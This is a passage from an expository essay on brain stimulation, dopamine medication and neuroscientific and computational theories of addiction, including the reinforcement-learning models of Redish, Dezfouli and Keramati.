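Stimulating other sites can have a more obvious effect. The neurologist Helen Mayberg treats depression by stimulating area 25, a small region of cortex near the base of the brain. In Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, she recalls that her first patient felt "a sudden feeling of great, great calm" and compared it to seeing the first shoots of spring. The feeling disappeared when the current stopped. Mayberg says that the lasting benefit for her patients comes gradually and is unrelated to euphoria.

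Stimulation can also cause mania or something close to it. *Hypomania with hypersexuality following bilateral anterior limb stimulation in obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes a 28-year-old man who became abnormally elated and preoccupied with sex, especially at 3 volts or more. Both effects went away when his doctors reduced the voltage to 1 volt. In another case, a woman with an electrode in the subthalamic nucleus, a common target in Parkinson's disease, tried to kiss her neurologists and went on clothes-buying binges. As the stimulation continued, she grew tense and hostile and came to believe her sons were plotting to take her money.

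The best-known request for more current came from a 33-year-old German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety. He had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens and went to a hospital in Tübingen for a new battery. The neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried different voltages and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10. At 1 volt, his happiness was about 2 and his anxiety 8. At 2 volts, they were 3 and 6. At 4 volts, his happiness reached 10, his anxiety vanished, and he gave a huge smile and said, "It's like being high on drugs." At 5 volts, the feeling was "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7.

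They agreed on 3 volts, which left him at a roughly normal level on both measures. The next day he asked Synofzik to raise the voltage, because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. The man went home with the setting at 3 volts, came to a few check-ups and then stopped coming.

Synofzik, Schlaepfer and the physician Joseph Fins discussed the case in a 2012 article, "How Happy Is Too Happy?". They found nothing wrong in principle with using stimulation to make people happier, but they objected on practical grounds that there was no good evidence it would benefit the person, it could do serious harm, and it was expensive. They added that patients do not decide how to set a heart pacemaker either. Lone Frank, who wrote the Nautilus article, replies that few patients understand heart rhythms but everyone is an expert on their own mood. Her reply is less persuasive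 if a higher voltage also changes the patient's judgement, as it may have done for the woman who bought clothes in binges. But the man in Tübingen made his request at 3 volts, when his mood was about normal. He had already tried the highest voltage they tested and did not ask to go back to it.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often patients ask for more stimulation. Mayberg predicts that doctors who stimulate the reward system "will wind up with people who demand more and more current". Schlaepfer says he has never seen even mild mania in patients whose medial forebrain bundle he stimulates, and that too much current there makes them feel, at worst, as if they had drunk too much coffee. The two favour rival targets for treating depression, so neither is disinterested. A patient may also want to keep the stimulation for a reason other than the one the doctor prescribed it for.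 One woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder was very happy with hers although it had not reduced her symptoms.

Schlaepfer's observation is striking because rats will press a lever thousands of times an hour to receive current in the medial forebrain bundle. The comparison is imperfect because his patients receive steady stimulation without working for it, and anatomists still debate which human fibres correspond to the rat's bundle. It is also unclear how much the treatment helps. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (Pallikaras and Shizgal, 2022) cites several studies in which a substantial proportion of patients improved quickly and stayed better, and case reports in which depression returned soon after the current stopped. But longer randomised trials had not shown a clear advantage over sham stimulation, in which patients have the implant but receive no current.

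### Dopamine medication in Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease kills neurons that release dopamine. Doctors treat it with levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and with dopamine agonists, which activate dopamine receptors directly. Patients take these drugs to move more easily, not to get high, and there are enough patients for researchers to compare large groups. Their treatment therefore provides a natural experiment on the effects of increased dopamine signalling.

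Some patients start to gamble, shop, use pornography or pursue a hobby compulsively. Others take far more of the medicine than they need to control their symptoms, which is called dopamine dysregulation syndrome. In specialist clinics, an estimated 3 to 4% of patients, roughly, have it. Overusing the medicine resembles wireheading more closely than the other compulsions do, because these patients act directly on their own reward system. A patient who gambles is still pursuing something in the outside world, but the medicine has made gambling much harder to resist.

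Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published the best-known figures in 2010, from a survey of 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. They looked for binge eating and compulsive gambling, buying and sexual behaviour. Among patients taking a dopamine agonist, 17.1% had at least one of the four, compared with 6.9% of those not taking one. Across the whole sample, 5.0% had a gambling problem and 5.7% bought compulsively.

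Doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, who may be more prone to compulsions anyway, but the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for age and other factors. The disease itself doesn't seem to cause the compulsions. In a later study, Weintraub and colleagues found that newly diagnosed patients who had not yet started medication reported compulsive symptoms about as often as healthy people did. Agonists have also caused compulsions in people without Parkinson's disease who take them for restless legs syndrome.

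Reducing the dose often helps. Eugenia Mamikonyan and colleagues reinterviewed 15 patients with such compulsions an average of 29 months later. The twelve who had stopped taking their agonist or cut the dose substantially all said their compulsion had eased or gone, and ten of them no longer met the criteria for a disorder. Many were taking more levodopa instead, and their movement had not noticeably worsened. The study was small and did not randomly assign patients to change their medication, so some might have recovered anyway. Stopping can also be hard because some patients who come off agonists have panic attacks, become depressed and crave the drug.

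Patients with these compulsions do not usually report intense pleasure. In experiments, levodopa has not made people rate experiences as more pleasant, and a shortage of dopamine does not seem to remove pleasure. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) cites studies in which Parkinson's patients enjoyed sugar, chocolate and vanilla milkshakes as much as other people did, even when they had become apathetic about seeking such rewards.

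## How drugs take over the reward system: theories and laboratory tests

Parkinson's medicines are designed to raise dopamine signalling. Cocaine, amphetamine, opioids, nicotine and alcohol also raise it, through different mechanisms, and many researchers have thought this shared effect explains why they can all be addictive.

A dopamine neuron normally ends its signal by pumping the dopamine it released back inside. Cocaine blocks the pump, so the dopamine lingers outside the cell. Amphetamine enters the neuron and makes the pump run in reverse, so dopamine flows out even when the neuron is not firing. Nicotine makes dopamine neurons fire more by activating receptors that normally respond to another chemical messenger, acetylcholine. Opioids such as heroin and morphine quieten neighbouring cells that normally inhibit dopamine neurons. Alcohol also makes dopamine neurons more active, but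 it acts on many kinds of receptor at once, and how it produces this effect is less clear.

A drug, like current from an electrode, reaches the reward system without first passing through the senses. Badiani, Caprioli and De Pirro (2019) add in *Opposite environmental gating of the experienced utility (‘liking’) and decision utility (‘wanting’)* that the body has no specialised mechanism for regulating how much of a drug an animal takes. But they doubt that dopamine alone can explain why drugs are rewarding.

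### Where the dopamine explanation falls short

Badiani's group let rats give themselves heroin and cocaine on alternate days. Some rats lived in the test chambers, and others lived elsewhere and visited identical chambers for each session. Rats make high-pitched calls when they play, mate or receive rewarding brain stimulation. The resident rats made more of these calls after heroin than after cocaine, while the visiting rats made more after cocaine. People in Rome who had long used both drugs showed the same pattern. They remembered heroin as more pleasant at home and cocaine as more pleasant elsewhere, and in some settings almost two thirds remembered cocaine as mainly unpleasant. These opposite effects of setting are hard to explain if both drugs are rewarding only because they raise dopamine.

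Heroin may not raise dopamine much in people addicted to it. *Investigating expectation and reward in human opioid addiction with [11C]raclopride PET* (Watson, Taylor and colleagues, 2013) describes scans of ten opioid-dependent men injected with a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors. Released dopamine competes for the same receptors, so a fall in tracer binding indicates a rise in dopamine. After the men were given 50 mg of heroin, their ratings of feeling "high" rose by an average of 52 points on a 100-point scale, but the scans detected no rise in dopamine. At a second scan, the men expected the same injection but received 1/500 of the dose. Seven thought they felt heroin, and the scans again detected no rise in dopamine.

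All ten were taking methadone or buprenorphine, prescribed opioids that may have dulled the response. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, add that the method is insensitive. By one estimate, dopamine has to rise fivefold to reduce tracer binding by 10%, so Watson's scans could have missed a substantial increase. In another study, morphine reduced binding by 8 to 9% in people who had used opioids without becoming dependent. But the people whose binding changed most reported less of a high, which one would not expect if dopamine produced the high.

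Experiments on rodents show more directly that dopamine contributes to opioid reward. Opioids make rodents' dopamine neurons fire more, and rodents take less heroin when researchers silence those neurons. But in one study that Robinson and Berridge cite, mice engineered to lack dopamine still learned to prefer a place where they had received morphine, so dopamine is probably not the only route to opioid reward.

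### Dopamine and drug pleasure

In the 1980s, the leading theory was that dopamine produced the pleasure of rewards. Robinson and Berridge believed it too, until experiments on rats gave unexpected results. A toxin had destroyed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the rats' striatum, the region that includes the nucleus accumbens. The rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own, but when the researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as normal rats do.

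These expressions were not fixed reflexes. The dopamine-depleted rats gaped in disgust at the taste after the same training that made normal rats averse to it. A drug that makes food more palatable without acting on dopamine also strengthened their response to a different sweet taste. Rats with so little dopamine have trouble starting movements, so their failure to seek food is weaker evidence about "wanting" than their facial expressions are about "liking". The human studies avoid this problem, and in them lowering dopamine reduced craving more than reported euphoria, but they lowered dopamine only partly.

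Some evidence does connect dopamine to the high. The medicine methylphenidate blocks the same pump as cocaine and acts much faster when injected into a vein than when taken as a pill. *Time-varying SUVr reflects the dynamics of dopamine increases during methylphenidate challenges* reports that in 20 healthy volunteers, dopamine rose faster after the injection, and the time dopamine took to peak was strongly related to how high they felt. Manza, Tomasi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural circuit selective for fast but not slow dopamine increases*, note that drugs are more addictive the faster they enter the brain. But an injection speeds up all of a drug's effects, and "high" may describe excitement as well as pleasure. The result shows that dopamine and the high can rise together, but does not establish that one produces the other.

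People will also work for a drug they say does nothing. Robinson and Berridge describe an experiment by Marian Fischman in which cocaine users could press one of two buttons. On one day, one button delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too low to cause any noticeable feeling or detectable change in heart rate or blood pressure. The users said both buttons were worthless and they had been trying them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine they believed was a placebo, although they would not work for a real placebo.

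Robinson and Berridge see this as "wanting" without conscious desire. It could also be plain reinforcement, without any pull towards the drug. Either way, the users did not keep pressing because of any pleasure they could report.

### Withdrawal and the opponent process

The psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed in the 1970s that the brain counteracts every strong feeling with an opposite one. A drug sets off a pleasant *a-process*, which triggers an unpleasant *b-process* that starts later and lasts longer. With repeated use, the a-process stays the same while the b-process grows. Suppose the a-process is worth 10 units of pleasure and the b-process at first takes away 2. The user feels 8 units better on the drug and 2 units worse when it wears off. If the b-process later grows to 9, the same dose makes the user feel only 1 unit better, then 9 units worse when it wears off.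 Escaping the after-effects of the last dose is now another reason to take the drug.

George Koob has spent decades looking for the b-process in the brain. In his account, reward circuits become less responsive and stress circuits become more active. He calls the resulting emotional state *hyperkatifeia*, from a Greek word for dejection. *The Dynorphin/κ-Opioid Receptor System at the Interface of Hyperalgesia/Hyperkatifeia and Addiction* (Marchette, Vendruscolo and Koob, 2025) focuses on dynorphin, a chemical messenger that reduces dopamine release. Rats given drugs that activate dynorphin's main receptor need a stronger current before they will work for brain stimulation. In opioid-dependent animals, interfering with the dynorphin system eases withdrawal and reduces addiction-like behaviour.

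The theory predicts that people with an addiction take drugs mainly to relieve distress and should stop once it has gone. Robinson and Berridge object that people often relapse months or years after withdrawal. Cocaine withdrawal is also fairly mild. One study they cite found modest symptoms that soon faded, with no lasting mood disturbance over 28 days. Some people reportedly relapse after good news, such as a promotion or a lottery win.

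Marchette and colleagues answer the first point by saying they think the distress outlasts the sweating and shaking. They cite research showing that people who had been off opioids for 6 to 38 months still reacted to painful stimuli with abnormally negative emotion. Late relapse is therefore a problem for the theory only if "withdrawal" means the first days or weeks. But the finding does not show that these emotions cause relapse, or that the drug caused the emotions. *Re-evaluating our focus in addiction* (2024) points out that people who are already anxious or stressed are more likely to become dependent when they use drugs to feel better. Extending the definition of withdrawal to cover any lasting unhappiness also makes the theory harder to refute.

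### Incentive sensitization

Robinson and Berridge based their 1993 theory on *sensitization*, a growing response to the same dose after repeated use. In susceptible animals, drugs such as cocaine and amphetamine trigger the release of more dopamine after repeated, spaced doses than they did at first, and the change can last for months or years. If dopamine produces "wanting", craving for the drug should grow whether or not the pleasure does, persist after withdrawal, and surge when something reminds the person of the drug. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically feel no craving during a long flight until near the end, when they will soon be able to smoke. If falling nicotine levels were the only cause, the craving would build throughout the flight.

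Experiments on rats can help separate this theory from the withdrawal account. Rats that can take cocaine continuously for six hours a day take a lot of it, so they should develop more tolerance and withdrawal. Other rats alternate between five minutes of access and 25 minutes without, and they take much less cocaine overall. Yet the rats with intermittent access later work harder for cocaine and relapse more readily. Their dopamine response has grown, while the rats with continuous access have a reduced response when researchers test them soon after the cocaine stops.

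The evidence for opioids is less clear. One experiment with fentanyl gave a similar result. But in a heroin experiment, the rats on the intermittent schedule took more of the drug in total, so either theory could explain why they sought it so eagerly. Robinson and Berridge accept that these experiments have not settled why opioid-seeking increases. They know of no study that has tested whether repeated opioid use sensitizes dopamine release in people.

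Volkow, Koob and other researchers think addiction involves too little dopamine signalling, which leaves the reward system less sensitive to drugs and other rewards. They point to brain scans in which people with addictions have fewer of one type of dopamine receptor. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use could have caused the loss, that it does not appear in some studies, and that the same people often respond strongly to drug cues. They add that an unfamiliar laboratory may suppress those responses. In one set of studies, cocaine users showed a sensitized dopamine response only when they could prepare the drug with their usual equipment.

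Other critics argue that the theory requires pleasure to fade as addiction grows, and that pleasure usually does not fade. Robinson and Berridge agree that there is little evidence that it does, but say that "wanting" only has to grow more than liking. They accept some blame for the confusion, since a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking going down. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more while their liking for it stayed high. This is what the theory predicts, but pleasure may have remained one of their reasons for drinking.

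Another experiment shows that "wanting" does not require pleasure. Berridge's group stimulated the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, whenever rats came near a rod that gave mildly painful shocks. Normal rats avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but the stimulated rats kept touching it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. This shows what the reward system can do when experimenters control it, though perhaps few people with addictions want a drug they dislike so completely.

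### Habit

Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins proposed that drug use starts out deliberate and becomes a habit as control over behaviour passes from the lower part of the striatum to the upper part. Under the test given in *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions* (2019), an animal is acting from habit if it keeps working for a reward it no longer values. The theory therefore predicts that people with an addiction will keep seeking a drug after it has lost its value to them.

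Some drug use clearly fits this description. Robinson and Berridge quote the psychologist Edwin Guthrie, who was recommending apples to a visitor as a way to avoid smoking when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. He had automatically lit a cigarette after finishing an apple. But people with addictions also have to find money, locate a dealer and negotiate a purchase, often in unfamiliar circumstances, which they cannot do by following a fixed routine. Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, also notes that drug-exposed animals often show no sign of habit when their choices are complex or when their actions still bring a reward. He thinks people choose drugs deliberately because they value them highly, especially when they feel bad.

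Everitt and his colleagues have since described addictive habits as having a "Must Do!" quality and proposed "incentive habits", which include motivation. This makes it easier to explain why someone would go to such lengths for a drug. It also brings the theory close to Robinson and Berridge's, because it now relies heavily on an intense urge. Robbins has suggested instead that the feeling of "Must Do!" may be a rationalisation of something more like a tic. That would explain Guthrie's cigarette much better than it would explain a search for a dealer. Habit theorists could also use Lüscher's distinction between seeking a drug and taking it, and claim only that the taking is habitual.

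Researchers still disagree about what "compulsive" means. In *Does compulsion explain addiction?*, Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition researchers use for animals, responding that persists despite harm, does not capture what clinicians see in patients. In *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, Ersche (2024) replies that Heinz and colleagues emphasise the differences between addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder and overlook the similarities. For example, they contrast the pleasure of alcohol with rituals that relieve anxiety, but she points out that some obsessive-compulsive behaviour, such as hoarding, is also positively reinforced.

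### Weakened control

*Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* (2026) calls the sensitization theory useful but incomplete, because it neglects the processes that normally limit motivation. Rita Goldstein and Nora Volkow had already made such a limit central to their theory, proposing that addiction weakens the prefrontal cortex, which helps people weigh consequences and resist impulses. *Neurobiological Pathways Underlying Opioid Addiction and Overdose* (2026) compares this region to a brake on the reward system. If the comparison is right, then of two people with equally strong cravings, the one whose prefrontal cortex works less well should give in more often.

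Brain scans do show altered prefrontal activity in people with addictions, but a scan taken after years of drug use cannot show whether the drug weakened the person's self-control or it was already weak. The theory may also fit some drugs better than others, since impulsivity predicts who will take stimulants but not who will take opioids. Robinson and Berridge accept that poor self-control contributes to addiction. Their main objection is that it matters only when the urge to take the drug is strong, and they think sensitized "wanting" produces that urge.

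Goldstein and Volkow can answer this, because they also argue that drug cues acquire too much importance. With Koob, they later combined several of these ideas into a cycle of three stages, which *Progressing from Simple to Multidimensional Models Towards a Biopsychosocial Framework of Addiction* (2026) describes as bingeing, withdrawal and preoccupation. The cycle explains more of what patients go through than any one of its parts does, but it is harder to test, because pleasure, misery and poor control can each explain a relapse.

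### Cues, craving and mood in daily life

Laboratory studies can show that a mechanism exists, but researchers have to follow drug users over time to learn whether it matters in ordinary life. A meta-analysis that Robinson and Berridge quote pooled such studies and found that each one-unit increase in measures of cues and craving was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use or relapse. Doubling the odds would raise a 20% chance of relapse to about 33%, not 40%. The finding makes it hard to dismiss craving as a side issue, but it doesn't favor the sensitization theory over the withdrawal theory, because both predict it.

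In *Influence of real-world cue exposure and mood states on drinking*, Meredith, Baskerville and colleagues (2025) tested the two theories together. Fifty people with alcohol use disorder filled in a diary each morning for two weeks. They recorded the previous day's mood and craving, how much they drank, and which of eight kinds of cue they had seen, such as a bar or people they usually drank with. If they drank that day, they reported their mood and the cues from before the first drink.

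People drank more on days when they had seen more kinds of cue, as the sensitization theory predicts, but they did not report more craving. When their mood was worse, they craved alcohol more, as the withdrawal theory predicts, but did not drink more. Bad moods also strengthened the link between cues and drinking, particularly among those who said they drank because they felt bad when they stopped. The two theories may therefore describe parts of the same process, in which distress makes a person more responsive to cues. However, the diaries cannot show that the cues caused the drinking, because someone who has already decided to drink is more likely to go to a bar.

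## Computer models of addiction as a fault in learning

A theory stated in words can often be reinterpreted to fit results it didn't predict, so some researchers have written their theories of addiction as equations and run them on a computer to predict how an animal would behave. Most of these models start from the reward prediction error and simulate what would happen if an electrode or a drug corrupted it.

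### False errors from an electrode

Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski proposed that the current in brain self-stimulation acts as a false prediction error. That would explain why rats learn to press the lever so quickly and why, as Shizgal notes, they typically stop soon after the current is turned off. When the stimulation they expect doesn't come, the error turns negative and the lever loses its value.

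However, Simmons and Gallistel found in 1994 that experienced rats still prefer a stronger current. Suppose the brain cannot represent a value above 10, and each strong burst adds 0.5 to a lever's value while each weak burst adds 0.1. The strong lever reaches the ceiling after 20 presses and the weak one after 100. After that, the rat should have no preference. Shizgal's proposed inhibitory signal would let the two levers settle at different values, because canceling a stronger burst takes a higher prediction.

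Light can be used to test this because it excites dopamine neurons directly, so an inhibitory signal should have much more trouble cancelling its effect. If false errors are the whole explanation, rats with long experience of the light should stop caring how strong it is. But when Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues weakened the light, their rats spent less time working for it, much as rats do for electrical stimulation. This is evidence against the simple account, but it isn't decisive, because the researchers kept varying the strength. The rats may not have had enough experience of any one setting for its value to reach the ceiling.

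### A drug signal that learning cannot cancel

In 2004 the neuroscientist David Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, applied the same idea to drugs. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, whether or not the user expected the drug. Redish represented this with an extra term, D, that no amount of learning can cancel. In the simplest case, where a cue leads straight to the drug, the error is:

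δ = max(r − V + D, D)

V is the value of the cue, and r is the ordinary part of the drug's reward, which the learner can come to expect. "Max" means the larger of the two quantities in the brackets, so the error never falls below D, however high V rises. For a natural reward, the error is r − V.

Suppose r is 1 for both the drug and a natural reward, D is 0.5, and the learner corrects V by a tenth of the error each time.

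| Pairings of cue and reward | Value of the natural reward's cue | Value of the drug's cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 11 | 0.69 | 1.03 |
| 31 | 0.96 | 2.03 |
| 111 | 1.00 | 6.03 |

The value of the natural reward's cue levels off at 1, the value of the reward itself. The value of the drug's cue passes 1 at the eleventh pairing and then rises by 0.05 with each pairing, without limit. By the 31st pairing it is above 2, the most that the cue for a natural reward twice as large could reach.

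The drug does not have to become more pleasant for this to happen. Redish stresses that the error is not pleasure, and he thinks V is closer to Robinson and Berridge's "wanting" than to "liking". Unlike their theory, the model produces a gradual move into addiction without sensitization, because D stays the same size.

In his own simulations, Redish used a much smaller D, 0.025, and let the agent choose between the drug and another reward. It chose the drug more often as it gained experience and less often when the alternative was larger. When the cost rose, its pursuit of natural rewards fell about twice as steeply as its pursuit of the drug. This difference in sensitivity to cost should grow with use, so Redish expected that paying people not to take a drug would work best early on. He contrasted his model with the economists' theory of "rational addiction", in which users consider the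 future but stay addicted because the pain of quitting comes sooner than the benefits. In his view, that theory predicts that drug users will respond to price much as they do for other goods.

The model also predicts that experienced animals will have two bursts of dopamine, one at the cue and one at the drug. Other researchers had already recorded both in rats trained with cocaine. This is only modest support, because cocaine would raise dopamine chemically under any learning rule.

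Redish called it "highly unlikely" that a drug's value could really grow for ever, and suggested that each dose might make dopamine slightly less effective. If the effect shrank by 1% with every dose, gains that started at 0.05 would never total more than 5, and the simulated agent would still behave in much the same way.

### The blocking test

Redish's most distinctive prediction is that *blocking* should not occur with drug cues. In blocking, an animal fails to learn about a new cue because an old one already predicts the reward. Suppose a tone predicts food perfectly, so its value is 1. If the experimenter adds a light and delivers the same food, the error is 1 − 1 = 0 and the light gains no value. With cocaine the error could never fall below D, so the light should gain value every time.

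Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this prediction in 2007, in an experiment that Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009) describe in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction*. One group of rats gave themselves cocaine while a tone played, and another group did so without a cue. Both groups then took cocaine with the tone and a light together. Afterwards, the light worked as a reward by itself for the second group but not for the first. The prediction was wrong, because the tone had blocked the first group from learning to associate the light with cocaine.

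The failure does not rule out false errors in general, because a burst of dopamine stimulation did overcome blocking in Millard and colleagues' experiment, as Redish's equation implies. The faulty assumption may be that cocaine reliably produces such a burst at the moment of each dose. Dezfouli and colleagues note that the brief surges of dopamine under cocaine follow the amount of drug in the brain, not the animal's actions or outside events. Such surges would do little to help a rat learn about a particular light.

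### A baseline that rises with use

Dezfouli and colleagues kept the D term but changed what the brain compares a reward with. In their model it measures each reward against a baseline, ρ, which is normally the average of recent rewards. Every dose of cocaine pushes the baseline a little above that average, and natural rewards let it drift back. In the one-step case, the error becomes:

δ = max(r − V + D, D) − ρ

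With D at 0.5, the drug's value stops rising once the baseline ρ reaches 0.5, because the error is then zero. A new cue added at that point gains no value, so the model reproduces blocking. If ρ rises further, the drug's value starts to fall, as it did late in the paper's simulation.

The same baseline also lowers the value of other rewards, which Redish's model left unchanged. If the baseline should be 0.2 but is 0.6, a natural reward of 1 counts as only 0.4 instead of 0.8. The model also penalizes waiting more, because it subtracts the baseline at every step. The more simulated agents had used drugs, the more likely they were to take a small reward now over a larger one later.

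Dezfouli and colleagues also made their agent choose between freezing and pressing a lever that gave it a shock and then a reward. The shock always deterred the agent from pressing for a natural reward, but deterred it from pressing for cocaine only until it had used the drug for a long time. If the shock comes after the drug instead, the "max" discards it, so the agent presses however severe the shock is, even when it has hardly used the drug. Dezfouli and colleagues call this prediction questionable and suggest replacing the "max" with something less strict. Their model also cannot explain why only some rats persist through punishment, or why relapse happens, because a drug cue in the model loses its value once the drug stops coming.

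### Knowing better and doing it anyway

Many people with addictions say they know that taking the drug is a mistake. A model that gives the drug a single value cannot represent this conflict. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2013) therefore divides a decision into levels. For example, making tea is a single choice at the top level, several steps at a lower level (boiling water, putting tea in the pot), and a long series of movements at the bottom. The top level learns fastest, and its values help train the level below through dopamine connections that run from the lower part of the striatum towards the upper part.

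In this model, a drug adds an amount D each time a value passes down a level. Suppose a drug is worth 10 but brings a punishment worth −16. The value at the top level is −6, which is correct. If D is 2 and there are five levels, the values from top to bottom are −6, −4, −2, 0 and 2. The person judges the drug to be a bad choice, but taking it still has a positive value at the lowest level. With practice, control shifts towards the lower levels because their estimates become more precise. A natural reward has no D, so all five levels end up with the same value.

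Some evidence fits this account. Willuhn and colleagues recorded dopamine in rats over three weeks of cocaine use. Cues for the drug soon triggered dopamine release in the lower striatum, but triggered it in part of the upper striatum only after long training. This later response disappeared when the researchers damaged the lower striatum on the same side of the brain. Keramati and Gutkin also make a riskier prediction. If punishment starts to follow the drug, the cue should soon push dopamine below its usual level in the lower striatum while still raising it in the upper striatum.

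The model also accounts for blocking, but only after enough training on the first cue for every level to finish learning about it. After moderate training, the lower levels should still learn about a second cue, even when the reward is food. Repeating the blocking experiment with different amounts of training would test this. Like other theories based on habit, the model is less convincing as an account of how people obtain drugs.

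### Drugs as a bodily need

Four years later Keramati helped to write a model that puts planning in charge. Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, treat cocaine much as the body treats food or warmth. The brain tries to keep some internal quantity, perhaps connected with dopamine in the striatum, near a set point. A dose is rewarding to the extent that it brings the quantity closer:

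reward = |h* − h| − |h* − (h + k)|

Here h is the current level, h* is the set point, and k is how much one dose raises the level. Suppose h* is 10 and k is 8. At a level of 4, a dose takes the rat from 6 below the set point to 2 above it, so the reward is 4. At a level of 8, the same dose takes the rat from 2 below to 6 above, so the reward is −4. The rat should wait until the level drops below 6 before pressing again.

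Each dose also raises the set point slightly, and time away from the drug lowers it. This explains why rats with access to cocaine for one hour a day take a steady amount, while those with six hours gradually take much more. In the simulation, 23 hours off the drug undoes the effect of one hour on it, but 18 hours off cannot undo the effect of six. The researchers predict that three hours a day would hold intake steady, even in rats whose intake had already escalated.

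They tested another prediction by secretly cutting the dose during a session. In the example, a rat used to large doses waits until its level is just under 6. If one dose now adds 1 instead of 8, the rat is still far below the set point and should press rapidly until it catches up. In earlier models, rats press as soon as their level falls below the set point, so they would have no shortfall to make up and would settle into a faster rhythm. When the researchers cut the dose to an eighth for 21 rats, the first two gaps between doses were significantly shorter than the later, steadier ones. The result favours their model over the earlier ones, though a rat might also press faster out of frustration at getting less than it expected.

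Keramati and colleagues argue that habit cannot explain why rats space their doses so evenly. A rat acting from habit would keep taking the drug after it had had enough. Once it learned that the drug had become unpleasant, it would then wait too long before taking more. But this argument applies only to habits that ignore the rat's internal state. A rat could learn one habit for when its drug level is low and another for when it is high, without planning anything.

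The model implies that someone whose level already matched the set point would get no reward from a first dose of cocaine. The paper accepts this odd consequence and suggests that the drug appeals mainly to people with an existing deficit, and that barren cages may create such a deficit in most laboratory rats.

### Several faults behind the same behaviour

All four models, three of which Keramati helped develop, can produce a simulated animal that keeps seeking a drug despite punishment. In Redish's model, the drug's value grows until it outweighs the punishment. In the second, a slowly rising baseline lets the value build up over long use. In the layered model, low-level habits override a sound judgement, and in the last, the animal plans sensibly to meet an inflated need. A simulation can show that a mechanism can produce a behaviour, but not that the mechanism operates in the brain. To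 find out whether it does, researchers need experiments for which the models predict different results, such as the blocking test and the cut in dose.

More than one of these faults could be real. *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) defends the view that addiction is a failure of the brain's decision-making machinery, which can go wrong in several places. It might overvalue the drug when planning or in its habits, regulate a bodily need around the wrong set point, or discount the future too steeply. Two people who take the same drug may therefore need different treatment. This helps explain why addicted people differ so much, but it also makes the theory hard to refute unless researchers can identify a person's fault by some means other than their drug use. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) still calls the definition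 of addiction elusive.

The fault can also arise without a drug. In 2019 Dimitri Ognibene, Vincenzo Fiore and Xiaosi Gu simulated an agent with limited capacity to explore and plan. The agent could get stuck on an action that gave a large immediate reward but then led to a complex mix of uncertain bad consequences, because it could not work those consequences out. The risk grew with the complexity of the environment. Their model may explain compulsive gambling, which involves no drug.

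### Tests of planning and habit

Science in the Classroom's *How cocaine addiction can change the brain* describes a test of whether people with an addiction rely more on habit. Patients with cocaine use disorder and a comparison group learned to respond to stimuli for rewards, some of which then became worthless. The patients responded more often than the comparison group for the worthless rewards, but about as often for the rewards that still had value.

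The patients also did worse on a control task in which the researchers told participants directly which stimuli to ignore. What looks like habit may therefore be trouble holding back any kind of response, or trouble following instructions. The comparison also cannot show whether cocaine caused the difference or the patients already differed before they used it.

Animal experiments can get closer to the cause. In *The selective D3Receptor antagonist VK4-116 reverses loss of insight caused by self-administration of cocaine in rats* (2024), rats that had taken either cocaine or sucrose were tested on inference after four weeks without either. In the test, a rat first learns that two cues go together, and later that one of them predicts food. If it can combine the two facts, it should expect food after the other cue as well. Past cocaine use impaired this inference, and a drug that blocks one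 type of dopamine receptor reversed the impairment. However, cocaine may have impaired learning of the original pairs rather than the ability to combine facts. The researchers gave the blocker before the training sessions, so it could have helped with either.

### Comparing the models with patients

In Redish's model, the term D makes prediction errors too large when someone takes a drug. People addicted to cocaine seem to have the opposite problem with other rewards. Neuroscience News' *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System* summarises a brain-imaging study in which their prediction-error signals were weaker than normal in the ventral striatum and orbitofrontal cortex. The signals reflected expected rewards normally but responded less to the rewards people received. Rutgers' *Amid Cocaine Addiction, the Brain Struggles to Evaluate Which Behaviors Will Be Rewarding* suggests that this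 makes it harder for long-term users to judge the benefits of other activities.

Dezfouli and colleagues had predicted smaller errors for natural rewards after long drug use, so the study partly supports them. But a raised baseline takes the same amount off every error, so it would not make the signal less responsive to reward size. Redish's suggestion that dopamine becomes less effective fits the findings better, because that would shrink large rewards by more than small ones.

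Parkinson's disease offers another comparison, because doctors know what medication a patient takes and can change the dose. *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework for studying addiction-relevant mechanisms* (2026) uses these patients to examine theories of addiction. In Redish's model, D raises the value of whatever leads to the drug, so it should make patients want their pills. Some patients do overuse their medicine, but more start to gamble or shop compulsively, which the model can explain only if the medicine also exaggerates the errors that other rewards produce. The review also cites recent evidence that dopamine signals vary across the brain and with the situation, in which case a single D is too simple.

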